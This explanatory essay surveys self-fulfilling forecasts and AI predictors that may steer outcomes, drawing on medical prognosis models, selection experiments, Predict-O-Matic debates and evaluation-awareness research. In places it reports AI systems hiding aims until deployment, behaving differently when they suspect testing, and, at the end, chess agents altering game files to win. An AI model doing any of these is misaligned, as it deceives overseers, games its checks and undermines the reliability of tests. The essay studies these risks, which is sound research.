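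Training on open questions avoids most leakage, but people may act on a forecast before the outcome is known. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane told Hürriyet Daily News, in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that its forecasts were "probably already having a small impact", because customers use them when they trade. How much a forecast can affect the outcome depends on the question. ForecastBench includes questions on share prices and armed conflict, and a customer's trades can move a price within minutes but hardly affect the number of battles.

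A program that has announced a 90 percent forecast will score far better if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the program only answers questions, it has no further output that could influence the event. An agent that also places trades or sends messages does, and training that rewards its forecasts on live questions could reinforce actions that make those forecasts come true.

Betting creates a similar financial stake. FutureSearch, another startup, bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and the Hindustan Times reports a 6 percent gain since June on an initial $100,000. The company profits if the events it has backed occur. Such bets can also move the prices that other forecasters, including AI programs, use as evidence.

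### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Most research on forecast feedback is theoretical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and finds that researchers had tried many of the proposed remedies only on theoretical models or synthetic data. Its two main examples come from hospitals. In one, a forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt extra care that prevents the readmission. In the other, a forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies.

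*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical cancer centre to show that a model can cause harm of this kind while appearing to work well. The centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It trains a model on its records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

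Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind and used to treat them all.

| Tumour | Forecast of survival | Survival when all had radiotherapy | Survival once the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60%, treated |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20%, untreated |

Researchers usually judge such a model by its discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 while 20 more patients die.

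Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. They consider one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. If the treatment harms no group and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the model's discrimination stays the same or improves after it comes into use. If the hospital used to treat everybody, an improvement means that patients with poor forecasts have lost a treatment that helped them, whereas if it used to treat nobody, patients with good forecasts have gained one.

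Checking calibration would reveal the problem in the example, since only 20 percent of the patients with a 40 percent survival forecast now survive, but researchers report calibration much less often than discrimination. Good calibration can also mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because its forecasts stay correct only if the changes in treatment made no difference to survival.

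If the centre retrained the model on the new records, the model would forecast 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumours. Doctors would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20 percent of these patients would survive. Because the forecast would match the outcome, the model would be stable, and further retraining would never restore the treatment. The harm comes from the centre's rule of withholding treatment when forecast survival is low, not from any preference for deaths in the program.

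These are proofs and numerical experiments, so they show that harm can go unnoticed but not how often it does. Real records contain the kind of error that starts the process. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Those patients had fared better because they received more aggressive care. A hospital that followed the model by treating them less aggressively would have removed the reason for their low risk.

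### Withdrawing life support

Doctors often have to predict whether someone in a coma after a cardiac arrest will recover. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,391 comatose patients, of whom 1,431 died after their doctors limited or withdrew life support. Thirty-eight international experts reviewed these deaths and judged that 913 patients, or 64 percent, would have had a chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

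That figure is an expert judgement about something nobody observed, and the patients' chances of recovery may have been small. If the 913 patients had an average chance of 5 percent, about 46 of them would have recovered, and at 20 percent about 183 would have. Some withdrawals may also have been based more on the wishes of the patient or family than on the prognosis. The study therefore suggests that poor prognoses cause some of the deaths they predict, but it can't show how many. The forecasts came from doctors, but a computer model would have the same effect if its users acted on it in the same way.

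Mayli M.'s post *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* distinguishes two kinds of case. A "transformative" prophecy changes the outcome, as when a patient who would have recovered dies because of a false test result. An "operative" one changes only how the outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors withdraw treatment. The sociologist Biggs's counterfactual test counts only the first kind as self-fulfilling, but the records look identical in both. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, the paper the post is based on, concludes that doctors can't learn from a mistaken poor prognosis once they have acted on it. Any program trained on the records can't learn from the mistake either.

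A fixed rule can hide medical progress too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold, so none of them receives ECMO, and the hospital won't find out if the machines improve enough to help them.

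Possible remedies need some outcomes that the forecast did not influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that followed from earlier predictions, and looking for patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast. These patients may differ from the rest, for example by being younger, so the comparison can still mislead. A hospital could avoid this by giving a random group standard care regardless of the model's forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak point out an ethical problem with this, since some people in that group would miss care that the model would have recommended.

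### Epidemics, elections and storms

An epidemic projection can prove wrong because people act on it. If a model projects many deaths, governments may close schools and people may stay home, so fewer die. The public may then conclude that the model was wrong and trust the next projection less. Fybish and Susnjak list this among the risks of forecast feedback, but they describe the mechanism without measuring its effect.

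Measuring how much a forecast changes the outcome it predicts would be difficult. Suppose a model projects 10,000 deaths from an epidemic and 2,000 people die. The projection may have saved 8,000 lives, but the model may also have overestimated how fast the disease spreads, or people may have reacted to news of full hospitals, as they would have without any projection. Comparing regions that received projections at different times would help, but officials tend to publish sooner where the outbreak looks worse, so differences in deaths could reflect the severity of the outbreak rather than the effect of the projection. A projection of what will happen if nobody changes their behaviour is also a conditional forecast, so a lower death toll after everybody has changed their behaviour doesn't refute it.

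An election forecast could affect the result by changing turnout. A voter who reads that her candidate has a 95 percent chance of winning may not bother to vote, and a supporter of the other candidate may give up. These effects work in opposite directions, so it is uncertain which candidate the forecast would help. The effect must also be large to change the winner. If a candidate would otherwise win by 520,000 votes to 480,000, she would lose only if more than one in thirteen of her supporters stayed home while all of her opponent's supporters still voted. A smaller effect would still make a forecast of her vote share wrong.

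Turnout figures alone can't isolate the effect of forecasts, because races with forecasts near 50 percent also attract more advertising and campaigning, which themselves raise turnout. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see different forecasts removes this confounder, but if it asks them whether they intend to vote, it measures stated intentions rather than actual voting.

Weather warnings affect losses without affecting the weather. Fybish and Susnjak therefore rate the performative effect of a hurricane forecast as negligible, although they consider its value to society immense because evacuations can save lives. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself: people find it credible, they use it, the system is sensitive to that use, and the predicted result then comes about. Hurricane forecasts fail the third condition because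 a hurricane isn't sensitive to what people do with the forecast.

The same storm can produce feedback if a model forecasts a different quantity, such as deaths. The model's predictions would be wrong whenever its warning led people to evacuate the coast. If developers retrained it on records from well-warned cities, it would learn that severe hurricanes kill few people, much as a readmission model learns that high-risk patients do well once they have received extra care. Using those forecasts to decide whether to issue a warning could cause a disaster. Estimating how many lives warnings save is also difficult. The most dangerous storms get the most urgent warnings, so places with strong warnings may have more deaths than places without, and researchers would have to compare storms of similar strength.

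### Training that learns to shift its own data

The field cases involve feedback but provide little evidence about whether a forecaster would learn to use it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with tasks simple enough that any learner rewarded for shifting its own data should learn to shift it.

In one task, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, each of which is zero on average. Training scores it by squared error, so predicting 0 for both would be best if the predictions didn't affect the numbers. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for B, the next value of A is exactly 0. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for B every time reduces this to about 1.25, because the worse prediction of B adds 0.25 but the error from A disappears.

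Ordinary training almost never discovered this, because it treats each number that appears as given.

The researchers then added an outer loop that selects among learners. In this method, population-based training, many learners train side by side. After a set number of steps, the outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters their learning settings. With large populations, the learners often ended up exploiting the link between B and A, even though the loss function and the training inside each learner were unchanged. Learners that happened to guess high for B had a more predictable A, so they scored better and the outer loop copied them. A company that keeps whichever version of its forecaster has the better live score applies the same kind of selection.

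The other task tested short-sighted reinforcement learning. A program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of zero, training counts only the current reward, so the program should defect. It defected under ordinary training, but population-based training with large populations often produced cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made cooperation more likely.

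Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop selected after every step, before any later reward could affect selection. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a copy's current and past actions. A copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher and the outer loop is more likely to select it.

To test this, they used Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They gave it a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The program usually repeats its previous action, so its records contain many cooperations that followed cooperation and many defections that followed defection, which makes the estimates for the two actions nearly equal. The researchers then tried a setup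 without this correlation, in which an outer loop adjusted the program to raise its reward summed over a set number of steps. Cooperation appeared there only when the sum covered more than one step.

A discount factor of zero thus protects less than it seems to. It sets the objective horizon the developer intends, but an action can still get credit for the effects of earlier actions in the data the program generates.

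The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, so selection is less likely to favour cooperation. Context swapping reduced the behaviour to near ordinary levels in both tasks, with some exceptions. With ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time.

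### A simulated news feed

A recommender system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Suppose half of a site's readers click on sports 90 percent of the time, and the best guess about the other half is right 50 percent of the time. The system's overall accuracy is 70 percent. If the second half leave, accuracy rises to 90 percent, although the system has learned nothing new.

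Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site where this was possible. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers grew more or less loyal to the site depending on how much they liked the top article. A small neural network chose the article, and the researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training of 20 networks, with 20 runs of each method.

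The outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader remained. Among networks with less than 60 percent accuracy, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly good predictors can exploit their influence. Context swapping, which had worked in the simple tasks, didn't work here.

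The researchers built the feedback into the simulation, so the result can't show how much a real news feed changes its readers. Ordinary training also changed the simulated readers, so the comparison shows only the additional change from selecting on live accuracy. This result held only under certain settings, one of which was that readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

Training on human feedback could create the same incentive in a chat model. Krueger and colleagues point out that a model could raise its ratings by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. If a company trains on ratings it collected once, the new model's answers can't change those ratings, although the model can still learn to flatter, for example by bending a forecast towards the user's view. If the company instead keeps whichever version earns the best ratings from returning users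 over several months, a version that gradually made its users less critical would have an advantage. The results with simulated readers suggest that this could happen without any training step designed to change people, but they don't show how large the effect would be with real users.

### Selection on live results

At both the cancer centre and the simulated news site, the system's outputs influence outcomes, but retraining at the cancer centre would not exploit this influence. The news site's outer loop did exploit it, because it compared learners after their outputs had taken effect. The Q-learning runs show that this distinction can become unclear when a program learns from records of its own actions.

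Leaderboards already rank language-model forecasters on live questions, and developers keep the changes that improve the ranking. This selection probably creates only weak pressure to steer outcomes for now, because a forecast that few people act on barely changes the outcome, and almost no forecast would change something like a count of battles. The pressure would grow as customers came to rely on the same few forecasters, particularly for prices. A developer could remove it by sealing the forecasts used to compare versions until the events are over, so that no version could benefit from influencing the outcome.

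## Predictors that have to predict themselves

A developer who seals forecasts until the events are over removes the reward for influencing those events, but people still act on published forecasts. In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. It proved far too high. Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, suggests that the forecast may have contributed to its own error, since it helped set off the international response. A predictor asked how many cases would actually occur would have had to predict how governments would respond to its answer.

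Such a predictor cannot answer some questions correctly. Suppose someone asks a machine that can reply only "yes" or "no" whether its next answer will be "no". If it answers "yes", it has predicted a "no" and is wrong. If it answers "no", it has predicted that it would not answer "no" and is wrong again. More knowledge or computing power would not help. Answering with probabilities would not help either, because the machine also has no correct answer when asked how likely it is to announce a number below 50 percent.

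For most questions, some forecast would still be correct after its announcement, but the predictor needs some representation of itself to find it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why the standard theories of rational agents offer little help. Those theories are "dualistic", meaning that the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only fixed kinds of input and output with it, like a person playing a video game. They also require the agent to be larger than the environment. A predictor running on a real computer is a small part of the world it models, and it can't hold a complete copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on without end.

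### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to forecast anything by adjusting itself to reduce its errors. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist disagree about whether it will end up manipulating the world. Demski has since written that he doesn't confidently endorse any of their views. The characters' arguments involve several mechanisms, which call for different safeguards.

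Retraining alone can lead a predictor to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this with a model in which either A or B happens each day. A machine announces one of them at random, with the probability it assigns to each from the evidence so far. If it announces A, A follows 99 percent of the time. If it announces B, B always follows. The machine does not account for its own effect on the outcome. When half of its announcements are B, B happens on 50.5 percent of days, so the machine raises its estimate of B to 50.5 percent and announces B more often, which makes B more frequent still. Each such correction reduces A's share by a hundredth of its current value, so that share falls from 50 percent to 18 after a hundred corrections and to 2.5 after three hundred.

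The machine drifts to B because a prediction of B, once announced, comes true slightly more reliably than a prediction of A. It never compares a world of A with a world of B, so it would drift the same way if A were a ceasefire that holds and B one that collapses. Demski describes a similar drift with a person who often does what the machine predicts. Each forecast makes the person's behaviour more regular, and the machine then learns the regularity. Drift doesn't always settle. Neckties stayed in business dress for a long time because it was common knowledge that they were the fashion, but other fashions lose their appeal once everybody has adopted them.

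Freezing a predictor's parameters does not fully prevent self-fulfilling predictions. John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) describes a hypothetical case in which operators repeatedly ask a predictor the same question while giving it current news, including its own last answer. Each answer changes the situation and therefore the next answer, until the predictor reaches one that happens to remain correct after it is given. Consequence-invariant training would not stop this, because the process involves no training.

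A predictor can also search for a self-consistent forecast before announcing anything, by drafting a forecast, working out how people would respond, and correcting the draft. Maxwell shows how this could happen by accident. A predictor simulates itself, the simulated predictor simulates another, and the innermost one runs out of memory and gives no answer. The predictor one level up then forecasts a world without a published forecast, the next one up forecasts a world where people have read that forecast, and so on. For the bank whose chance of failing depends on the announced chance, successive levels would compute about 10, 12, 13 and 14 percent, approaching the self-consistent forecast of 14.6 percent. Monthly retraining would produce the same forecasts over several months.

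Other algorithms deliberately search for self-consistent forecasts. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, does this with an exhaustive search that takes a great deal of computation. Demski notes that such a search lets people choose among the self-consistent forecasts, and the rule they use to choose can give the system an aim. In 1954 work on elections that Sempere quotes, Herbert Simon proved that there is always a forecast that comes true and leaves the winner unchanged, although other forecasts may come true and elect the candidate who would otherwise have lost. This suggests a neutral rule of always announcing a forecast that leaves the winner unchanged. To follow it, a predictor would have to know who would have won without a forecast, and many questions have no obvious equivalent of "the same winner".

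The story's remaining mechanism is competition among hypotheses inside the predictor. A Bayesian predictor gives a weight to each of many hypotheses, which make their own forecasts. After every event, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the event, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Demski supposes that hypotheses can also write to a diagnostic log that engineers read.

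Suppose a hypothesis with 10 percent of the weight produces a message that the server room is about to flood, and gives a 90 percent chance that the engineers will move the servers tonight. The other hypotheses did not predict the message and give the move a 1 percent chance. If the engineers move the servers, the manipulative hypothesis's weight rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009) = 91 percent. The predictor as a whole gave the move only a 9.9 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.81, so the hypothesis gained weight while the predictor's overall accuracy suffered.

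A hypothesis that made the world easier to predict would gain no advantage this way, because its rivals would score better too, so competition between hypotheses favours surprises. A forecaster optimised as a whole for its live score would instead face pressure to make the world more predictable. The story illustrates this with George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever, which is horrible but makes for "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

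Betting markets reward surprises in the same way, since a trader profits most from an event that others consider unlikely. Sempere's example is a 2017 poll from an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica. The poll put the musician Kid Rock four points ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a sitting US senator. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. A person who claimed to have started the firm had boasted about the poll in a chat room for bettors. A political scientist who followed the case thought the motive was mainly to fool the press, so the case is better evidence that a fake poll can move a price than that people publish fake polls to profit from bets.

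It is less clear that parts of a neural network compete like this. The story ends with a cluster of connections inside the machine that plans strategically and survives because its forecasts are useful. But training a network adjusts one set of parameters and does not weigh rival hypotheses. Demski connects the two through the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network works mostly because training strengthens a few small parts of it that were good from the start. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested that one such part might begin by writing random text to the log and gain an advantage by predicting its own text, without planning anything. This could happen only if the network had to predict the log. The argument applies to systems that keep learning while people use them. Demski agrees that it does not apply to a fixed set of training records, because no part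 of the network can influence them.

### Leaving the predictor out of its model

Developers might avoid some of these mechanisms by building a predictor that does not represent itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. His system would take in data, perhaps everything on the internet, and build a probabilistic model of the world with no concept of "me". Since the model would not include the system's output, the system could not weigh the effects of different outputs. Users would ask, for example, how a person would be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. Byrnes expected such questions to produce human-like solutions, which would be easier to understand than strange ones.

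One critic of the oracle proposal agreed that a self-unaware system would probably be safe, but doubted that anyone could build one and saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system was self-unaware. Another suggested excluding all data the system had influenced, but thought this nearly impossible for a machine that operates in the world. Byrnes, who had presented the idea as brainstorming, replaced it with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), which starts from systems that learn by predicting one part of their data from the rest. He later said he was no longer excited about this direction either.

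Maxwell's version allows the predictor to appear in its own model. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), he argued that the model might contain a machine that makes accurate forecasts, but that the predictor would treat this machine like any other object unless programmers wrote special code to connect the two. He offered the prize for a convincing account of how such a system could go wrong.

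Hubinger replied that training would make the connection by itself, because it tends to favour simple networks. If the data forced a network to model its own forecasting, separate parts for making forecasts and describing the forecaster would hold the same information twice. Using the same parts for both, which Maxwell called an "ego", would be simpler. Maxwell answered that carrying out a process does not provide knowledge of it. A file compression program has no advantage in compressing its own source code, and people have to study neuroscience even though they have brains. Hubinger pointed out that people predict their own behaviour quite well without neuroscience, and that this is the kind of self-knowledge at issue.

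How far Hubinger's argument applies depends on the training data. ERA5 contains nothing about GraphCast, so that network has no duplicate information to merge. The internet contains descriptions of language models and a lot of text they wrote, and researchers have tested how much such models know about themselves. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, added that if a network's forecasts influenced the data used to score it, training would favour networks that work out their own effects. He thought it probably would not if the data were fixed and the network was frozen after training. Maxwell objected that a network can't know its forecast while it is still computing it. Demski thought it would not need to, because a predictor could guess its own answers well enough once they had become regular.

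Maxwell himself later found a problem that does not depend on self-knowledge. Suppose that predictor A has no concept of itself, but in its data another predictor, B, is always right. A minister is about to ask B whether a bank will fail and will act on the reply. A makes forecasts by drafting a story and revising whatever seems implausible. Since B is never wrong, a story in which B announces failure and the bank survives seems implausible, so A changes either the announcement or the bank's fate. Two kinds of story remain, one in which B announces failure and the bank fails, and one in which B announces survival and the bank survives. A has found the self-consistent forecasts without modelling itself. If B is a copy of A, these forecasts are also A's own.

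In reply to a commenter, Maxwell conceded that this was not certain to happen, since a revision that made one part of the story more plausible could make another part less plausible. But the self-consistent stories would still be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find them. A system that keeps a million partial drafts and discards the unlikely ones could produce the same result.

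His remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if everybody ignored its forecast and those of every other highly accurate predictor. The user can then ask what would happen after a particular action. The predictor no longer has to account for the effects of its own forecast, but its answer describes a hypothetical world, and forecasting programs have so far been weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

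One reply to Maxwell describes how a mistaken self-description could become true. Suppose the predictor's model includes a metal box on a desk that always announces whichever self-fulfilling forecast will lead to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely it is that their digital records will survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how carefully the user protects them, which depends on what the box announces. A low forecast would make the user keep more on paper and buy more paperclips, so the model implies that the box will announce the lowest self-consistent number. The predictor therefore gives that number, and it is correct. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* also counts unspoken beliefs as self-fulfilling, as when thinking "I'm confident" makes a person more confident, and the paperclip belief works the same way. The example doesn't explain why training would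 produce that description of the box rather than a duller one, such as "its forecasts come true", but it does show that accuracy would not correct the description.

The same reply warns that conditional questions may not help. If people mostly take a certain action after the box has advised it, a forecast conditional on that action is about worlds the box has already influenced. The reply suggests asking only what will happen if the user acts immediately, with no time to receive another forecast.

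### Agents inside hypotheses

A hypothesis in the server-room example gained weight by influencing people, which didn't require it to understand what it was doing. Paul Christiano's argument concerns hypotheses that contain intelligent beings. He imagines an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. Each additional bit in a program's length halves its starting weight, a rule known as the universal prior. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and forecasts with the rest.

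Some short programs compute whole universes, because simple rules can produce complicated results if they run for long enough. Intelligent beings could evolve in some of these universes. They could realise that a predictor elsewhere might be treating their universe as a hypothesis, and arrange for the universe's output to match the predictor's data. Their forecasts would be correct for years. Then, when an important decision depended on the next forecast, they would change that forecast to suit themselves.

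Past accuracy can't distinguish a program containing such agents from an honest one, because two programs that have fitted all the data equally well keep the ratio of their starting weights. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the agents' program is 1,010, the agents' program starts with about 0.1 percent of the combined weight and still has it after a million correct forecasts. If the agents' program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it has 99.9 percent. Christiano thinks the agents' program could be competitive, because the honest program has to specify both the laws of physics and the place in the universe that the data come from, while the agents can work out for themselves which predictors are worth influencing.

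According to Kosoy, if the changed forecast turns out to be false, the predictor reduces the agents' weight, but the damage may already be irreversible. If the forecast fulfils itself, the agents gain weight.

The argument depends on enormous computing power. No real computer can run every program, and one that could run only a few would not simulate a universe in which life evolves over billions of years. Kosoy adds that the predictor would have to be powerful enough to work out what the agents would choose to announce. A weather network is far too small for this, so its good behaviour is not evidence against the argument.

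Limited computing power does not remove the problem entirely, because it also excludes the honest program. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that a Bayesian system with limited resources considers only hypotheses that are easy to compute, so it is wrongly certain that the world is easy to compute too. Without a perfect honest hypothesis, the best forecast within the system's limits may come from a procedure that reasons about goals. For instance, a program that predicts a grandmaster's moves may have to look for good moves itself. Such a procedure would normally represent the people the forecast is about, not outsiders trying to influence it. Whether it could acquire aims of its own is a separate question.

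### Does accuracy favour choosing by consequences?

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* makes the broader claim that the most accurate predictors will tend to choose their outputs by what those outputs would cause, even if they were trained only on old records. Hard forecasting problems favour general reasoning, and a system that reasoned well enough could work out how to influence events at its first opportunity, even if it had never done so in training.

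A commenter replied that training does not reward a predictor for influencing events. The training data come from a period when people used an earlier predictor, so the forecasts of a candidate replacement cannot affect the data. Giving up accuracy today to make tomorrow's events easier to predict would therefore only lower the candidate's score. Training would produce a predictor that plans ahead in this way only if it also rewarded the later benefit, as live selection does.

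The reply is correct about what training rewards, but the original argument is about behaviour that doesn't appear during training. A predictor with a hidden aim could forecast honestly on old records, where it has no influence, and act on the aim only after people started using it. Its training loss would match a harmless predictor's. The commenter observed that this is also true of a network that forecasts perfectly in training and then crashes, or one that then displays a picture of a paperclip, and nobody expects training to produce either.

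The post's defender had argued that a network would forecast honestly until it understood its situation, and would then start to deceive its developers. The commenter answered that training improves a network gradually, so the network would at first hide an aim imperfectly and would sometimes mistake a training example for a real opportunity to act on it. If that happened once in a thousand examples, a billion examples would contain a million such errors, each pushing the parameters away from the aim. Training could correct these errors by making the network better at hiding, but the commenter thought it would be much simpler for the network to stop planning.

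The comparison with crashes is incomplete, because there is reason to expect capable predictors to reason about consequences but no reason to expect them to crash. Still, a predictor can reason about the consequences of a central bank's decisions without choosing its own forecasts for the effects they would have. Training on old records rewards that reasoning, but it neither rewards nor penalizes choosing forecasts this way. The participants were therefore arguing about whether a network that chooses forecasts for their effects is simpler, or easier for training to reach, than one that doesn't, and neither had evidence about that.

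They also discussed predictors that developers retrain on data their own forecasts have affected. The defender pointed out that such a predictor could make events so random that no rival could forecast them better. The commenter answered that retraining would not settle on a predictor that does this. If the predictor's influence has left an event with a 52 percent chance, retraining moves the forecast to 52 percent because that fits the data better. It does not reward the predictor for pushing the chance closer to 50 percent.

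### Forecasting a future that other AI systems write

A predictor without aims can still output text that reflects the aims of something else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines this problem, treating a language model as a predictor of how a document would continue. A researcher who wants a solution to a hard problem could write the title and opening lines of a paper that solves it, dated 2040, and let the model complete it. An accurate model has to predict who would be writing such papers in 2040, and the most likely author may be an AI system. If that system would try to mislead its readers, an accurate prediction of its paper would be misleading too.

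Asking a predictive model for better work makes it more likely to imitate an AI author. Suppose the model predicts that AI systems will write 20 percent of the papers in a field, and that their papers will be ten times as likely as people's to solve a given problem. AI systems will then have written 0.2 × 10 / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) = 71 percent of the papers that solve it. If one in ten of these AI authors aimed to mislead, about 7 percent of the model's solutions would imitate a misleading author, although the model itself would not aim to mislead anyone.

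Adding "written by a human" to the title page is a weak safeguard because an AI system could write those words too, and the model treats them only as evidence about the author. Byrnes's question about a world without advanced AI has a related weakness. The harder the problem, the less likely people are to solve it unaided, so a model asked to continue a document in which they apparently did may treat the solution as a sign that an AI system was involved. Asking for modest advances is safer because people could plausibly have made those advances themselves, but it is also less useful.

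A model may have to predict its own text. A chat model writes each reply as a continuation of a conversation that contains its earlier replies. If several of those were careless, a pure predictor should continue carelessly, since they are evidence of a careless author. An agent trying to do well would answer properly anyway. A programmer can also make use of a predictor's tendency to continue a pattern. After a few examples of small edits that speed up a program without affecting its safety checks, a predictor should continue with edits of the same kind, whereas an agent that training had rewarded for speed might rewrite the checks as well.

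## Experiments with general language models

A predictor needs some description of itself to foresee the effects of its own answers. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of language models, but only experiments can show whether the model applies them to itself.

### What the models know about themselves

A network can learn something about an author by learning to predict text. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained to predict the next character in records of chess games. A probe on its activations could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 much more accurately than a probe on a network with random parameters. Beginners and masters play different moves, so estimating a player's skill improves the prediction. A chat model could apply the same ability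 to a conversation that contains its own earlier replies.

Direct tests of self-knowledge date from 2023 and 2024. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) lists seven categories of task in the 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) summarises the tasks as asking models to report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify the setting they are running in and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. Correct answers to the factual questions are weak evidence of a self-model, because developers can train a model to state its name and maker.

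A harder test is to train a model to have a habit and then ask it about itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts experiments from early 2025 in which models that made high-risk decisions or wrote insecure code could describe these tendencies without being trained to. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces this ability. A rank-1 adapter, an add-on that can shift a layer's output in only one direction, was enough. Adding one fixed pattern to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. But the ability did not appear in every case, and the patterns for different tasks were independent of one another. This looks more like separate facts about habits than the single "ego" that Hubinger and Maxwell argued about.

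Models can also recognise that people are testing them. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus reasoned unprompted that a search task might be a test, and in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the precise purpose of a safety test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites newer figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised tests in 12.5 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 45.5 percent. Without being asked, Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 11.0 percent of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 percent. Opus 4.6 therefore recognised tests about twenty times as often as it mentioned them unprompted, so testers who rely on a model to mention its suspicion will miss most cases.

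Models' ability to tell test prompts from ordinary ones does not seem to come from training on rewards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separated the two in all six models tested, with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In Olmo, a family of openly available models, the distinction was already present in the base model, which was trained only to predict text. It grew when developers trained the model on examples of good answers, then stayed stable. The probes may partly detect the style of test questions, and they show only that the information is present, not that the models use it.

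Other experiments suggest that language models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one in which researchers inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, and the rate of covert actions changed. Models that voice suspicion also often behave more safely. A weather model has no variable for whether it is being tested, so its accuracy on past weather is a fair guide to how well it will predict tomorrow's. Good behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to how a language model will behave elsewhere, because the model may be responding to the test itself.

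### Agents that play against Stockfish

A chess engine can only output legal moves. In early 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language-model agents more freedom in the same game. It told them to win as Black against Stockfish. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that it let them enter their moves by typing commands on the computer. None of them could beat Stockfish by playing chess. Some consulted an engine or altered the game's files instead.

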